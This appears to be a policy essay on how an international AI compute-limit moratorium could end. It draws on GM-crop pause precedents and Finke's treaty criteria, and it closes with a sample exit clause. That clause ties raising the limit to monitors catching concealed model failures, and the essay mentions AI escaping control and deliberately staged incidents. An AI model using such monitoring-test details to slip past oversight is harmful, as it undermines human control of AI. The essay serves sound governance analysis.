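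A substantive condition ties the end of a pause to the reason for it. It fails when nobody can tell whether it has been met, as in Kenya. The EU's condition worked because it required a law on labelling and tracing, and anyone could check whether that law existed. But labelling and tracing show what a product is without showing that it is safe, and governments that still distrusted the crops kept them out of their fields by other means. Conditions that are easy to check tend to leave the safety question unresolved in this way.

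Drafters can also let a named body decide whether to end the moratorium, because it can weigh evidence that no formula covers. The body needs expertise, authority and an agreed standard to apply. Switzerland's expert biosafety committee could only give advice, and Kenya's cabinet had the authority to decide but no agreed standard.

Some small AI pauses have already left the decision to end them to a named body. The US Commerce Department decided when Anthropic's withdrawn models could return in July, and Anthropic will decide whether its postponed training run can start in January. Both bodies can act quickly, but neither published a test beforehand that an outsider could use to predict or dispute its decision.

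### Finke's conditions for relaxing an AI agreement

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a paper for a July workshop in Seoul, is the most systematic treatment of the question for AI. Finke looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer. None of them specified an achievement that would end the whole treaty. Their terms for ending obligations mostly covered members that wanted to leave early.

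In his scenario, China and the NATO countries agree to limit the computing power used for any training run. Some countries with modest AI abilities don't join, and members comply mainly to protect their reputations. A relaxation condition is one that raises the limit when it is met, ideally as part of a series of gradual increases.

Finke judges such conditions by four criteria. Accuracy means the condition tracks whether the danger has fallen, even when companies try to satisfy it artificially or opponents try to block it. Preservation of sovereignty means a government that changes its mind has a plausible way out. Verifiability means everyone can tell when the condition has been met. Precedent means a similar condition has worked in an earlier treaty. He ranks them in this order, from most to least important, on the assumption that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear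 war in the 1960s and also expect great economic benefits from it.

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No relaxation condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| Absence of AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
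| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions to be specified later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Preparedness here covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with effects such as unemployment and cyberattacks. Finke rates its verifiability as medium, which seems generous given the long argument over whether scientists agree about modified food. But verifiability depends on the test. He mentions work by Zou and colleagues in which paid testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a model produce harmful output. No tester succeeded on all ten test cases, but when the challenge opened to the public, several people did within five days. A condition based on the private test would have been easy to verify, but it would have given the wrong result.

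His medium accuracy score in the incidents row also looks too high. As Finke says, a quiet period under a limit shows little about models above it. Someone who wanted to keep the limit could also cause an incident on purpose. One database he cites lists 370 AI incidents in 2025, with 211 attributed to malicious actors.

Finke recommends an agreement that lasts five years. At the start, the members set up an organisation to propose conditions for relaxing the agreement's restrictions. These conditions must address AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The members then have to agree to them. If they can't within the five years, they may extend the agreement by two more years or end it. A member can withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far,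 which took about four months, so that members have time to respond if an outsider starts to catch up.

He includes the withdrawal clause reluctantly, and would drop it if no outsider could catch up. According to The Rundown AI (2026), OpenAI's safety framework similarly allows adjustments if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This is understandable for a company facing competitors, but if every developer had such a clause, the least careful one could trigger all the others' clauses.

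The biosafety record suggests that members would do better to change Finke's plan by adopting a modest condition for ending the moratorium at the start and improving it later. The Swiss, as in Finke's plan, imposed a restriction first and meant to work out the conditions for ending it afterward. That work ran late, and then parliament cancelled it. Finke's plan allows five years with no intermediate deadlines, so members could discover in the last month that they had never agreed on anything.

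A fixed limit on computing also loosens over time because training methods keep improving. If training efficiency doubled every year, a run at the limit after five years would achieve what would have taken 32 times as much computing at the start. Members who thought they had five years to settle the conditions would have less time unless they kept lowering the limit.

### Scientific consensus, public support and better monitors

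The superintelligence statement of October 2025, whose wording appears in Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, calls for a ban until there is both a scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. In Switzerland, researchers reported no harm in 2012, but public opposition kept the pause going. Under the statement, public opposition could likewise keep the ban in place even if every scientist were satisfied that proceeding was safe.

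That may be what the signatories want. One of them wrote in Asia Times that the statement calls for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. This position is defensible, because people are entitled to refuse a technology that might replace them even if it is safe. But a law based on it should say openly that safety isn't the only test, and decide whose support counts. Switzerland could hold a referendum, but no such procedure exists for the whole world.

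Public support may also depend on the science. A reply to *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex, 2025) quotes a poll in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, and only 5% supported fast, unregulated development. Many of the 64% might change their minds if the proof arrived, but many Swiss did not change theirs. Kenya's experience also suggests that a government that relies on its experts without involving the public may end up in court. The demand for public support is therefore worth keeping in some form, although the statement is vague about it.

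Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, propose a worldwide halt until the field has "justified confidence" that progress can resume without catastrophic risk. They accept that this might take decades of research. No government has designed a pause on modified organisms to last that long. India's and Switzerland's lasted mostly because few people there badly wanted the crops, whereas a great many people want more capable AI.

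Jakub Pachocki wants developers to reach a monitoring milestone before they cross a common limit, such as developing a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning. This milestone is more like the EU's condition on labelling, but it has the advantage that developers can do the research themselves and have a strong incentive to do it quickly, whereas only legislators could meet the EU's condition. However, the proposal doesn't specify how well the successor must work, so under a loose reading a company could reach the milestone with one that works badly.

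Zach Stein-Perlman raises a deeper objection in a reply to Davidmanheim: nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, and nobody is likely to find out soon. He is probably right if resuming means removing the limit. But evidence that it is safe to go slightly above the limit is much easier to get, and Pachocki envisages a series of limits. Each milestone should therefore allow the limit to rise by only one step.

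### A sample exit clause

A clause that applied these lessons to a limit on training compute might read as follows.

1. A developer may ask the Assessment Panel to raise the limit. The Panel shall double it if a monitor catches all of 300 concealed failures in each of two separate tests. An outside team shall design the failures and run them on the most capable model that the limit allows. Each developer may apply twice a year.
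2. The Panel shall decide within 60 days and publish its reasons. If it does not, the Council of members shall decide within a further 30 days.
3. Every 12 months the Council shall vote on whether to keep the limit where it is. Keeping it requires two-thirds of the members, a published list of the missing evidence, and a funded study to supply that evidence before the next vote. The Council may not cite the same gap again once a study has filled it. If the vote fails, the limit doubles.
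4. Any member or developer may request a review on the basis of new evidence, and the Panel shall reply with reasons within 30 days. If new evidence shows a serious danger, the Panel may lower the limit at once for up to 60 days, and the Council shall then confirm or cancel the change.
5. A member may withdraw with four months' notice, and shall publish its reasons.

Two tests are required because a monitor could pass one by luck. A monitor that misses 1% of failures would have about a 5% chance of catching all 300. If six developers each applied twice in a year with such monitors, there would be a 45% chance that at least one of them passed a single test. Requiring a second pass lowers that chance to below 3%.

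The gradual default reduces both dangers of a treaty pause, because a government can't end the limit by blocking a single vote and a minority can't keep it forever by refusing to agree. Five failed votes in a row would raise the limit 32-fold.

This is also the clause's most serious weakness. If no monitor ever passes and the members fall out, the limit rises anyway, with no evidence that the next step is safe. Barnett and Scher would certainly reject that. A limit that stayed until somebody met the condition would be safer in principle, but a powerful member that saw no prospect of an end would be more likely to use paragraph 5, and no wording can hold the United States or China to a limit that it has decided to abandon.

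The rule against citing the same gap twice would be hard to enforce. When the research programme reported, Swiss politicians found new reasons for waiting, and the arrival of gene editing then created a real new gap in the evidence. New gaps will appear faster in AI than they did in crop breeding.

The test could also mislead despite the statistics, because a monitor that works on today's best permitted model may fail on one trained with twice as much compute. This is a reason to raise the limit in small steps and keep the power to lower it again, though lowering it won't help if someone has already copied the new model. The members would still have to choose the Panel. It would be too willing to double the limit if most of its experts came from developers, while the 300 failures might become impossible to catch if most came from campaigners.
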